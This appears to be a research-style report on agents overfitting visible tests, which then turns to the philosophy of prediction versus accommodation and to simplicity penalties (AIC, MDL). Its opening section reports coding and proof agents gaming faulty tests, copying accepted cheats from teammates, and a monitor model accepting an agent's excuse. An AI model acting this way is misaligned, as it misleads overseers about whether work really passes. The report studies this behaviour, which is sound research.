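Code that treats some inputs differently has not necessarily overfitted its tests, since tax rules have thresholds and calendars have leap years. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines *visible-test overfitting* as behaviour specialized to, for example, the visible tests, their sample inputs or the strings they expect. It classifies an agent's change to Carbon, a date library, as an example. The agent's code gave a length of time as "6 weeks 3 days", but the tests expected a result calculated from the calendar. The agent noticed that the tests explicitly set the library's default conversion factors, and then made the code check whether a user had changed those factors from their defaults.

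The tests clearly prompted that check, but it applies to every user with the same settings, not just to the tested dates, and it could be exactly what the library's developers want. A reviewer can't tell from the tests alone whether it is a special-cased patch, because that depends on how the library is meant to treat default settings.

A plausible explanation can also lead a monitor to accept cheating. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, the instructions were to stop using two outdated setting names, but an altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and said this preserved compatibility with older programs. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Their monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short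 LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

Coding agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code, so a program that games a test can become an example for other agents. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench*, and each had one faulty test. The instructions told agents not to special-case test inputs or change the tests, and to abort and explain why if they could not complete the task. Code counted as cheating if it named particular test inputs, adjusted a value against the rules to satisfy a test, or modified the tests. A general formula that happened to fit the visible tests counted as honest.

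Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code submissions, each labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

That is the widest contrast in the study, and the size of the effect depends on the baseline. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

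| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The team instructions included a statement that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, which likely explains Luna's 44%. This accurate description of the checker was enough to make cheating much more common. In another experiment, 30 of 68 Luna agents that worked alone with this statement cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such statement.

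Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply supply a method, since the record contains code that passes a test every correct program fails. Evidence supports both. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68% with the code unchanged, so the label matters, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat, so rejecting a cheat did not make it harmless while other agents could still read it.

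The habit carried over to new problems only in some conditions. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% and 32% cheated, respectively. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

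Warnings worked best before the checker had accepted anything. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled "accepted". Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and the ranking of models may depend on the setting. According to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's experiments are also limited because, as in *ImpossibleBench*, honest agents could never get their code accepted, and because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

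The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (September 2026) describes a similar case among agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to change what a theorem meant without changing its text, so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The checker accepted the proof, and the system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents that searched the library for good techniques found the false proofs, and the group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

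## Should a theory earn more credit for predicting data than for fitting data already known?

Most people would trust a program more if it passed tests its builder had never seen than if the builder had seen them. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether scientific theories should be judged the same way. They call it *accommodation* when someone builds or adjusts a theory to fit known data, and *prediction* when a theory agrees with data its author did not use. *Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if it was accommodated.

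The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an early disagreement between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicted a surprising result had to be true, because luck could not explain the success. Mill wrote that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers would give them much weight.

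### Why the order might not matter

The rule "double the input" implies that an input of 5 gives 10, whether the observer wrote the rule before or after recording that case. If the support that evidence gives a theory depends only on the logical relation between them, it can't depend on which came first.

Anyone who thinks prediction earns a theory no extra credit has to explain why predictions seem so impressive. John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", offered an explanation in 1921. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. That reason makes the hypothesis better supported, so a pure guess gains nothing from being made before the data are seen.

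Colin Howson made a similar argument with probabilities. Suppose two general theories start out equally probable. One implies that a measurement will be 7. The other has an adjustable constant with ten equally probable settings, only one of which gives 7. The measurement is 7, and supporters of the second theory choose that setting. Their adjusted version started with a tenth of the first theory's probability, and since both imply the result, it still has a tenth afterwards. The theory that predicted the result is more probable only because its rival needed an adjustable constant, and the calculation would be the same if the measurement had been made before either theory was proposed.

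Paul Horwich argued that if we learn that someone required a theory to fit the data, the only relevant information is that the theory fits. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, replies that this merely restates the conclusion. Besides the data, the total evidence can include the fact that somebody predicted them, which might be relevant to whether the theory is true.

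Some predictivists have held that data give no support at all to a theory built to fit them. Ronald Giere argued that such data had no chance of refuting the theory. In Howson's counterexample, someone draws a ticket from an urn of black and white tickets 1,000 times, putting it back each time. The ticket is black 300 times, so the person concludes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws support this conclusion well, even though the person based it entirely on them.

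### Risky predictions and ad hoc repairs

Karl Popper held that a success should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory people would have expected something else. He thought supporters of Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history could adjust their explanations to suit any facts, so no prediction could put those theories at risk. But Popper did not think a successful prediction makes a theory probable, because he rejected inductive support altogether. He would at most "tentatively accept" a theory that had survived its tests.

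Popper calls a change to a theory *ad hoc* if its author introduces it to deal with one difficulty and nobody can test it any other way. Special-cased patches fit this description. For example, the exception "3 gives 6" has no consequences beyond the record that prompted it.

In real cases, a repair to a theory can look untestable for decades because nobody has thought of the test. In 1887 an experiment by Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. George FitzGerald proposed that objects moving through the ether change length by just enough to hide the effect. Brush (1999) reports in *Why was Relativity Accepted?* that physicists considered this proposal ad hoc because it did not follow from any plausible theory, while philosophers objected that no other experiment could test it. Adolf Grünbaum later argued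 that it had another testable consequence, which the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment of 1932 refuted.

Imre Lakatos judged a series of changes to a theory instead of a single change. In his account, scientists protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. He considered this acceptable as long as each new version predicts some unexpected fact and observers confirm some of these predictions. The patched add-one program fails this standard because none of its exceptions predicted anything new.

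Popper and Lakatos both counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. That makes the support for a theory depend on accidents, such as whether clouds delayed an observation by a month.

### The data a theory needed

Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that what matters is how the theorist built the theory. Evidence is *use-novel* if the theorist did not use it to construct the theory, even if everyone already knew it. By this standard, it doesn't matter when the evidence became known, but Douglas and Magnus (2013) point out in *State of the field* that it is harder to establish whether a theorist used evidence than when it became known. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions seem irrelevant to how well the evidence supports the theory.

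John Worrall, who developed the idea of use-novelty, avoids this objection by asking whether the theorist *needed* the data to build the theory. An observer of the doubling machine might start from the idea that it multiplies by a fixed number. The record "1 gives 2" sets that number to 2. The other two records then follow, so they support the rule even if the observer had all three from the start. The author of the add-one program, by contrast, needed "3 gives 6" to write the first exception and "5 gives 10" to write the second.

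Worrall's example is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of any particular colour. A physicist can work out the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark fringes it makes after passing through two slits. Those fringes support the claim about the wavelength only if there is independent reason to think that light is a wave. If the physicist then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit using that wavelength, the result supports the wave theory itself.

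Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light had a startling new consequence, a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. But Douglas and Magnus report that the French Academy's prize commission of 1819 concentrated on his many precise fringe measurements. They think it made no difference whether Fresnel had those measurements before he developed the mathematics, since he needed only the wavelength to calculate the results.

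However, how much data a theorist needs to fit a theory depends on the assumptions they start with. The observer may have got the idea that the machine multiplies by a fixed number from looking at all three records. Someone who started with "multiply by one number, then add another" would need two records to set both numbers, leaving only one as support.

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) describes a hypothetical case, closely based on a real one, in which it clearly matters whether the data were used to form the hypothesis. Police arrest a man running from a park where someone has just stabbed a drug dealer. He says he only saw the murder, and that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". Pacific Islanders make up about 1% of the city's population. Blood at the scene contains an unknown person's DNA, with a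 profile much more common among Samoans than in most other populations.

Mortera and Thompson assume that a guilty man who knew about the DNA finding would certainly blame a Samoan, while one who didn't know would do so with 5% probability. A truthful witness to a killing by a Samoan would say so in either case. If the defendant didn't know about the finding, his statement is 20 times as probable if he is a truthful witness as if he is the murderer. If he did know, it is equally probable either way. The blood is the same age in both cases, which differ only in whether he could have used the finding to make up his story.

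When a computer builds the model, it is harder to say what counts as using data. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained a neural network to detect cancer in small pictures of tissue from one hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on new slides from that hospital and 0.94 on slides from another. The training used none of the test pictures, but Pizzochero and Ratti think that most correct answers from such models still have a strong element of accommodation, because the new pictures contain patterns that the network was already trained to recognize.

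That may stretch the word "accommodating" too far. By the same reasoning, the rule "double the input" would be partly accommodating when it gives 14 for 7, since 7 follows the same pattern as 1, 3 and 5. But success on a close copy of the training data does deserve less credit than success on something quite different.

### What a prediction reveals about the theorist

Maher gives an example of why it could matter that somebody predicted the data. One person watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, reads back the random-looking results and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. Most people would put the chance of heads at about one half. Another person writes down the same 100 results before any tosses, and the first 99 come out as written. Most people would then be nearly certain that the 100th will be heads. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so the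 second person almost certainly has some reliable method, even if nobody knows what it is.

A smaller example shows how the reasoning works. Suppose a theorist is equally likely to be reliable, with each prediction having a 95% chance of being right, or guessing, with a 50% chance. If ten independent predictions all succeed, the probability that the theorist is reliable becomes

0.5 × 0.95^10 / (0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.5^10) ≈ 0.998.

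If the theorist instead fitted ten data points that were already known, either kind of theorist might have been certain to succeed. In that case the fit is equally probable for both, so the probability stays at 0.5. The third row below covers a hard fit, assuming that a reliable theorist would have a 90% chance of finding one and a guesser only 30%.

| Success | Chance if reliable | Chance if guessing | Probability of being reliable | Chance that the next prediction is right |
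|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten correct predictions | 0.599 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 95% |
| Ten points that anyone could fit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Ten points that guessers rarely fit | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 84% |

So accommodation can also be evidence of reliability, if it is something that a poor theorist would probably fail to achieve.

The result also depends on how many people make predictions. Douglas and Magnus cite Eric Barnes, who imagined a community of coin-flip forecasters. If the community is large enough, someone will succeed by luck. In a group of 1,000 guessers and one reliable theorist, an average of about 0.98 guessers would get all ten predictions right, while the theorist would have a 60% chance of doing so. A person with a perfect record would have only a 38% chance of being the reliable theorist.

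Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Whether someone predicted the tosses or watched them first then makes little difference, since anyone can see the pattern and continue it. Lange concludes that the original example depends on whether the results belong together rather than on prediction as such. In this report's terms, Maher's random-looking list is a lookup table, and 99 correct entries give no reason to trust the next one unless its author knew something about the tosses. The alternating sequence follows a short rule that anyone can inspect.

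Maher accepts that prediction earns no extra credit if the judge already knows how reliable the theorist's method is. He also accepts that it can count against a theory in contrived cases, such as when an experimenter asks for predictions only if the last toss was tails and the subject has said heads. Worrall goes further in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, arguing that Maher's account reveals no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

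### When prediction adds nothing

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, is a poor method only when the theorist fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same measurements. Penny Predictor builds her theory from the first part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator builds hers from the whole set. If Penny had fitted the measurement errors in the first part, she would probably have predicted the second part badly. Her success is therefore evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

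This advantage disappears if Penny and Annie propose the same theory, since its future accuracy cannot depend on who proposed it. It also disappears if a judge can examine both theories and compare them with Akaike's criterion, a score that weighs a model's fit against its number of adjustable parameters. In some cases, there is also hardly any risk of overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober give the example of Marsha, who measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Nobody would trust her conclusion more if she had guessed the width before measuring.

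The advantage remains when the judge doesn't know what the theories are or how their authors arrived at them. Most people are in roughly this position when they hear about results from an unfamiliar field.

Maher's coin example seems to conflict with this, because prediction still matters even though his two people give exactly the same list of 100 results. The judge can't tell from the list why it should be right, but a successful prediction is evidence that the predictor knows something the judge doesn't. This reason for preferring prediction largely disappears when the judge fully understands the theory. Roger White argues that some of it always remains, because even fully informed scientists cannot be sure how reliable their own methods are.

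Douglas and Magnus also doubt that a formula can replace prediction. Akaike's criterion depends on assumptions that it provides no way to check. It applies to curves and similar models, but nobody knows how to count the adjustable parameters of Newtonian mechanics as a whole. For a theory that broad, a successful prediction may be the best available evidence that theorists have not overfitted it to data they already had.

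### Mendeleev's missing elements

Brush (1995), in *Dynamics of Theory Change*, asked whether scientists give more weight to predictions than to fits with known data. Maher's main example is Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table of 1871, which arranged 62 elements by atomic weight so that their properties recurred at intervals. Mendeleev took three gaps in the table to be undiscovered elements and described their properties in detail. Chemists were sceptical, as they had been a few years earlier when John Newlands proposed a similar pattern and was asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order.

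Chemists then found gallium and scandium, which matched two of Mendeleev's descriptions of undiscovered elements. The Royal Society gave him a medal in 1882, four years before the discovery of the third element, germanium. Maher argues that the growth in evidence, from 62 elements to 64, was too small to explain this change of attitude. He thinks chemists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted the last two.

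Historians and philosophers still dispute this. Brush agrees that the predictions played a part in the table's acceptance, but Worrall and the chemist and philosopher Eric Scerri doubt that their novelty mattered. Mendeleev also predicted some elements that do not exist, and a fair count must include them. In the worked example above, one wrong prediction divides the odds of reliability by ten, while three correct ones multiply them by only about seven. But Mendeleev's correct predictions were far more detailed than predictions of a coin toss, so each deserves much more weight than a correct prediction in that example.

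Argon later provided a test of Lakatos's standard, because it had no place in the periodic table. Chemists added a new column for it. The column implied that there were other elements of the same kind, and chemists soon found neon and several more. Douglas and Magnus think that without these discoveries the new column would have looked ad hoc.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers twice defended Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, Neptune to explain the orbit of Uranus and Vulcan to explain the orbit of Mercury. Neither proposal was ad hoc in Popper's sense, because astronomers could test it by looking for the planet with a telescope. Zahar also called a hypothesis ad hoc if none of its new predictions had yet succeeded. Both proposals were ad hoc by that definition at first, and only the Neptune proposal stopped being ad hoc, because astronomers never found Vulcan.

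Astronomers could not have used any of these labels to decide in advance which planet to believe in, so they had to look. Those who agree with Mill can accept this without giving prediction extra credit, because the sighting of Neptune was additional evidence, which counts on every view.

Even a spectacular prediction can rest partly on false assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that critics of scientific realism cite claims, later proved entirely false, that astronomers used to calculate Neptune's position. Bode's law, a formula for the sizes of planetary orbits, correctly gave the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt, but Neptune turned up far from where the formula placed the next planet. Douglas and Magnus suggest that people could easily dismiss the two earlier successes as flukes because no theory explained why the formula should work.

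### Mercury and the bending of light

Mercury's *perihelion*, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts a little on every orbit. Lumen Learning's *Tests of General Relativity* explains that the pull of the other planets accounts for most of the shift but not all. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy since 1859. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that it follows from general relativity, his theory of gravity.

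Philosophers disagree about whether Einstein used Mercury's orbit to build general relativity. Zahar thought he did not, while *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (2010) describes the orbit as a target that guided his work. On Worrall's view, the disagreement matters less than it seems because the theory had no adjustable constant that Einstein could have set to match the orbit.

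The bending of starlight by the Sun was a prediction in the ordinary sense. Einstein first calculated a deflection of 0.87 seconds of arc, and German astronomers travelled to Crimea to measure it during the eclipse of August 1914. *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* (Brush, 2010) recounts that the war began and the Russians arrested the astronomers. Einstein revised his theory in 1915 and doubled the figure to 1.74. British expeditions reported in 1919 that they had confirmed it.

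If the Russians had let the Germans take accurate measurements, the Germans would have found 1.74 a year before Einstein did. The 1915 theory and its evidence would have been the same, but its most famous prediction would have counted as accommodation, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that timing itself matters. On Worrall's view, the evidence would have been just as good, because Einstein reached 1.74 without needing the measurement.

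The prediction certainly influenced British physicists. Earman and Glymour (1980) found that these physicists knew Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit but were not inclined to accept it before the eclipse results. Brush concludes that the results brought public fame and forced all physicists to take general relativity seriously. Yet the experts he studied considered Mercury the stronger evidence. Critics could explain the bending of light in other ways, such as refraction in an extended atmosphere around the Sun, and supporters of relativity needed several years to rule these out. Newton's theory also gave half the deflection that general relativity predicted, if light consisted of particles.

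Astronomers had already spent decades trying other explanations for Mercury's orbit. They could match it by slightly changing the power of distance in Newton's law of gravity, for example, but the changed law no longer fit the other planets. Mercury's case resembles the third row of the table above, in which a fit is good evidence because so few theorists could have achieved it.

Predictions also carry a risk, because observers who know what a theory implies may find what they expect. Some astronomers suspected that Arthur Eddington, a relativity enthusiast who led one of the British expeditions, had favoured data that agreed with the theory. A second team confirmed the result after an eclipse in 1922. Data that predate a theory are safer, since nobody could have skewed the measurements of Mercury's orbit towards relativity before it existed.

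Few physicists have claimed in public that predictions deserve extra credit. Brush names Arthur Compton, who thought he deserved more credit for predicting how X-rays scatter off electrons than Einstein did for explaining the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Neither physicists nor historians have endorsed Compton's claim, perhaps because Einstein had also predicted a previously unknown equation.

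A confirmed prediction can also be evidence for the wrong theory. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld combined relativity with Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons follow fixed orbits, and predicted a small change in the spectrum of light that atoms emit. Friedrich Paschen confirmed it the same year, and physicists treated the result as important evidence for both relativity and Bohr's model. About ten years later, physicists derived Sommerfeld's formula from quantum mechanics without using relativity directly and without the orbits, which they knew by then to be wrong.

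## Does preferring simpler models prevent memorizing?

According to Hitchcock and Sober, a judge who can examine two theories can compare them with Akaike's criterion, without waiting for either to make a successful prediction. The criterion is one of several scores that combine a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity. Such a penalty worsens a lookup table's score with every row stored. This is usually enough to reject a pure table, but a wrong rule with a few patches can still beat the right one.

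### Penalties for adjustable parameters

The two best-known scores are the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) and the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters the builder can adjust to fit the data, and n is the number of observations. L is the *likelihood*, the probability the model gives to the recorded data at its best-fitting parameter values. A better fit makes −2 ln L smaller, so lower scores are better.

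Suppose somebody tosses a coin 100 times and gets 58 heads. Norton uses tosses like these in *The Material Theory of Induction* to compare a fair coin, which has no adjustable parameters, with a coin whose chance of heads is adjustable. The last row below adds a lookup table, which gives each toss its own chance of heads, set to 0 or 1 to match the record.

| Model | k | −2 ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
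| Fair coin | 0 | 138.6 | 138.6 | 138.6 |
| Coin with an adjustable chance of heads | 1 | 136.1 | 138.1 | 140.7 |
| Lookup table | 100 | 0 | 200.0 | 460.5 |

The lookup table fits best because it gives the recorded sequence a probability of 1, but the penalties in AIC and BIC both put it last. The adjustable coin ranks first under AIC, and the fair coin ranks first under BIC. The fair coin ranks above the adjustable one for anything from 43 to 57 heads under AIC, and from 40 to 60 under BIC.

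AIC and BIC give different answers because they serve different purposes. AIC estimates how well a fitted model will do on new data from the same source. BIC approximates how probable the data are under a model before anyone fits its parameters, and is meant to find the model that the data make most probable. Navarro (2019), in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, describes a similar dispute in psychology over which prediction problem model selection should solve, and asks what purpose model selection serves when researchers know that all their models are wrong.

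Norton uses the coin to explain the size of AIC's penalty. The best-fitting chance of heads has a higher ln L than the true chance on the tosses used to fit it, by an average of 1/2, because it fits the random variation in those tosses. On new tosses, its ln L is lower than that of the true chance by an average of 1/2. The ln L on the old tosses therefore overstates the ln L on new ones by an average of 1, and each further parameter adds another 1. AIC doubles both ln L and this correction, so the penalty is 2 per parameter.

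This derivation assumes that there are many tosses per parameter and that the true chance of heads is one the model allows. The lookup table has only one toss per parameter, so the derivation doesn't justify the table's score of 200.

### Forster and Sober's argument

Philosophers had traditionally held that data cannot settle what kind of curve to fit, and left that choice to prior probabilities, background theory or a preference for simplicity. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, replied that Akaike's result lets the data inform the choice, because it gives an estimate of how accurately each kind of curve will predict. On their argument, people can prefer simple curves without believing that nature is simple, because a more flexible family of curves can follow more of the noise in the data,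 and the estimate includes a penalty that corrects for this.

Norton accepts the mathematics but thinks Forster and Sober drew too much from it when they extended the argument to the choice between Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy and Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy. AIC is meant for finding a relation hidden by random noise, and the choice between those theories did not depend mainly on noise. The same objection applies to programs for games or text editing, whose records usually contain no noise.

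For data without noise, Norton offers a simpler score as an analogy, the number of recorded points that a curve hits minus its number of parameters. A straight line has two parameters and can hit all three of the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), so it scores 1. Many cubic curves also hit all three, but cubics have four parameters and score −1. A score of at least zero means that only one curve of that kind hits those points. By the same count, a three-row lookup table scores 0, because its author needs every record to fill in the rows and has none left to test it. This is close to Worrall's view that data support a theory only if the theorist did not need them to build it. However, if the true curve is a cubic, the straight line's better score is misleading.

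Norton also summarizes two published objections. In 1997, Scott De Vito argued that AIC depends on the language used to describe the models, as Goodman's "grue" example suggests. Malcolm Forster answered that AIC depends on the number of dimensions in which a model can vary, which rewording does not change. In 2002, Wayne Myrvold and William Harper described cases in which AIC picks a hypothesis that extrapolates badly. Norton replies that nobody should expect AIC to extrapolate well if the truth lies outside the models being compared. This defends the theorem but does little to help someone modelling an unfamiliar game, who cannot know whether any of the candidates is true.

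Norton's own example is a bigger problem for using AIC to prevent memorizing. A builder fits a model with two parameters, then declares one of the fitted values a fixed part of the model. The predictions are the same, but k is lower by one, so the new version has a better AIC. In the coin example, somebody who has seen the 58 heads could propose a coin whose chance of heads is exactly 0.58. With no adjustable parameters, it has an AIC of 136.1, better than either of the other coins.

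This trick helps a lookup table even more. If a programmer writes all 100 results into it as constants, k and the AIC are both 0, and no model of the tosses can score lower. Programmers routinely write constants and exceptions into their code, so counting adjustable parameters is a poor defence against programs that memorize.

### Counting bits

The *minimum description length* principle (MDL) also penalizes what the author has written in. It prefers the model M with the smallest value of

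L(M) + L(D given M).

In this formula, L is a length in bits, not a likelihood. L(M) is the length of the model's description, and L(D given M) is the number of extra bits needed to recover the recorded data D given the model. The aim is to find the shortest complete description of the data, on the view that a description can be much shorter than the data only if it captures some regularity in them.

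Suppose the history contains 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Storing them all takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose that a 200-bit rule gets j of the labels wrong. To correct an error, it is enough to list its position, because the right label is the opposite of the rule's answer. Ten bits can number 1,024 positions, so each exception takes about 10 bits and the total is

200 + 10j.

This is less than 1,000 as long as j is below 80.

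| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels stored | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200-bit rule with 79 exceptions | 200 | 790 | 990 |
| 200-bit rule with 5 exceptions | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 260-bit rule with no exceptions | 260 | 0 | 260 |

With the penalty, any of the three rules scores better than the table. But suppose the 260-bit rule is the true one, and the 200-bit rule lacks a clause that matters for five of the records. With five patches, the wrong rule needs 250 bits and wins by 10. If the clause mattered for seven records, the patched rule would need 270 bits and the true rule would win. MDL therefore favours a wrong rule until its patches take more bits than the missing clause would.

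If the history contains no cases that the clause affects, as can happen with the tiebreak in Aguilar Martín's board game, the wrong rule fits the history without patches. A longer history that also lacks such cases will not help.

The penalty can even favour a table over a correct rule. If the shortest correct rule took 1,500 bits, storing the 1,000 labels would take less space. In the *SpecBench* compiler project, the lookup table was much shorter than the working compiler, so a preference for shorter code would have favoured the table. With enough visible tests, the table would have become the longer program, but nobody can know in advance how many that would take.

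A short total is strong evidence of some pattern in the labels. There are 2^1,000 possible sets of labels but fewer than 2^901 descriptions of 900 bits or less, so if the labels came from fair coin tosses, the chance of saving 100 bits or more would be less than 1 in 2^99. But a short total doesn't show that the rule captures the whole pattern. Even for a 200-bit rule with no exceptions, the Occam bound guarantees only that the error is below about 14%, with 95% confidence, and it requires the records to be independent random draws.

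The threshold of 80 exceptions also depends on how one encodes the list. Describing the whole set of positions at once is more efficient than numbering them separately and raises the threshold to about 240, so a rule that is wrong on nearly a quarter of the records can still beat the table.

### When the shortest program is hard to find or wrong

Program length depends on the programming language, as the "grue" example illustrates. The effect is limited because a programmer can always write a translator from one general-purpose language to another. If the translator takes 5,000 bits, changing languages can lengthen the shortest program by at most about 5,000 bits. This hardly matters for a history of a billion labels, but for a history of 1,000 labels it could easily change which model counts as simpler.

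No program can find the shortest program for every possible set of data. If one could, a programmer could use it in a small program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. But the small program prints that string and is far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Builders therefore rely on substitutes. The prompt in *Narcissus*, a program synthesis system, tells a language model to choose the simplest program, the one with the "fewest nodes / constructs", when several are correct. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has a language model write programs that predict what someone will do next, and instructs it to keep them concise. The paper justifies this by saying that Ray Solomonoff's theory of inference demonstrated that the shortest program generating the data is the best scientific model.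 This overstates the theory, because Solomonoff's method, which can't be computed exactly, combines the predictions of all programs that fit the data and gives shorter ones more weight.

A numerical penalty has a fixed strength, unlike an instruction to be concise. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a system that learns to explain observations as programs with several steps. It scores each program by multiplying its error by a constant λ, greater than 1, for every step. If λ were 1.1, a ten-step program would beat a five-step one only if it reduced the error by more than 38%. But a program with zero error scores zero however long it is, so the penalty would not count against a lookup table that reproduced the history perfectly. A consistency check would accept that table too.

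The truth may also be complicated. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) argues that simplifying a model improves its predictions when the simplifying assumptions are reliable and harms them when they are wrong. It may be reasonable to assume that an untested drug has no effect until there is evidence of one. But aspirin has well-known effects on the body, so it makes more sense to expect several side effects from it than none. Dubova and colleagues also point out that some extremely complex models have predicted the shapes of proteins and improved climate forecasts.

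They distinguish two kinds of simplicity that people often confuse. A model can be simple because few patterns of data would fit it, or because it has few meaningful parts. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many parts but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is simple only in the first sense. Lookup tables are dangerous because they are so flexible that some table fits any history. Penalizing the number of parts can miss this flexibility, and it may remove parts that the world really has. For example, in one game in the Tycho experiments, the short addition rule was false and the 24-entry table was right.

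A programmer can shorten a program's main code by moving its special cases into a separate data file, but the program still depends on those cases just as much. Some facts, such as the layout of a level, are data and can usefully be moved. A penalty on program length still has to count the data file, or the builder can hide a table of stored cases there.

### Asking an agent to simplify

In July 2026, Rodionov published a direct test of whether prompts to simplify help an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3. An earlier agent by Rodionov had combined an executable world model, simplification prompts and a replay check, so it was unclear which of them helped. The new study added them one at a time, in four variants of a coding agent:

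- The *textual* variant keeps a written description of the game. It can run code but does not have to maintain a program of the game.
- The *executable* variant must also maintain a program of the game and a planner, in whatever form it likes.
- The *simplification* variant also receives repeated prompts to simplify both.
- The *verification* variant adds a fixed structure for the program, templates, and tools that replay every recorded attempt and compare the predicted screens with the real ones.

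The prompts came whenever the agent handed back control, usually at the end of a level. There was one short prompt early in the game and a series of four later. They told the agent to assume that the real game was simpler than its current model, replace special cases with shared rules, move facts about particular levels into compact data, and test each simplification against the record. Nothing measured the program's length, and Rodionov describes the prompts as a practical proxy for MDL.

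The verification variant also had direct measures against memorizing. Its instructions prohibited loading recorded observations into the program, which rules out the crudest lookup tables. The agent could patch individual screens that it could not explain. However, the replay tool reported every patch as a warning, and the agent had instructions to treat each one as "unresolved modeling debt".

Rodionov ran each variant once on each of the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both at high and extra-high reasoning effort, for a total of 400 playthroughs. The table gives average scores, with token use in brackets. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, counted here in millions and weighted by their relative prices.

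| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (81) | 33.54 (66) | 30.60 (127) | 39.16 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (98) | 44.72 (104) | 53.10 (177) | 53.72 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (63) | 51.16 (54) | 58.35 (138) | 65.64 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (68) | 69.70 (74) | 73.09 (163) | 74.78 (222) |

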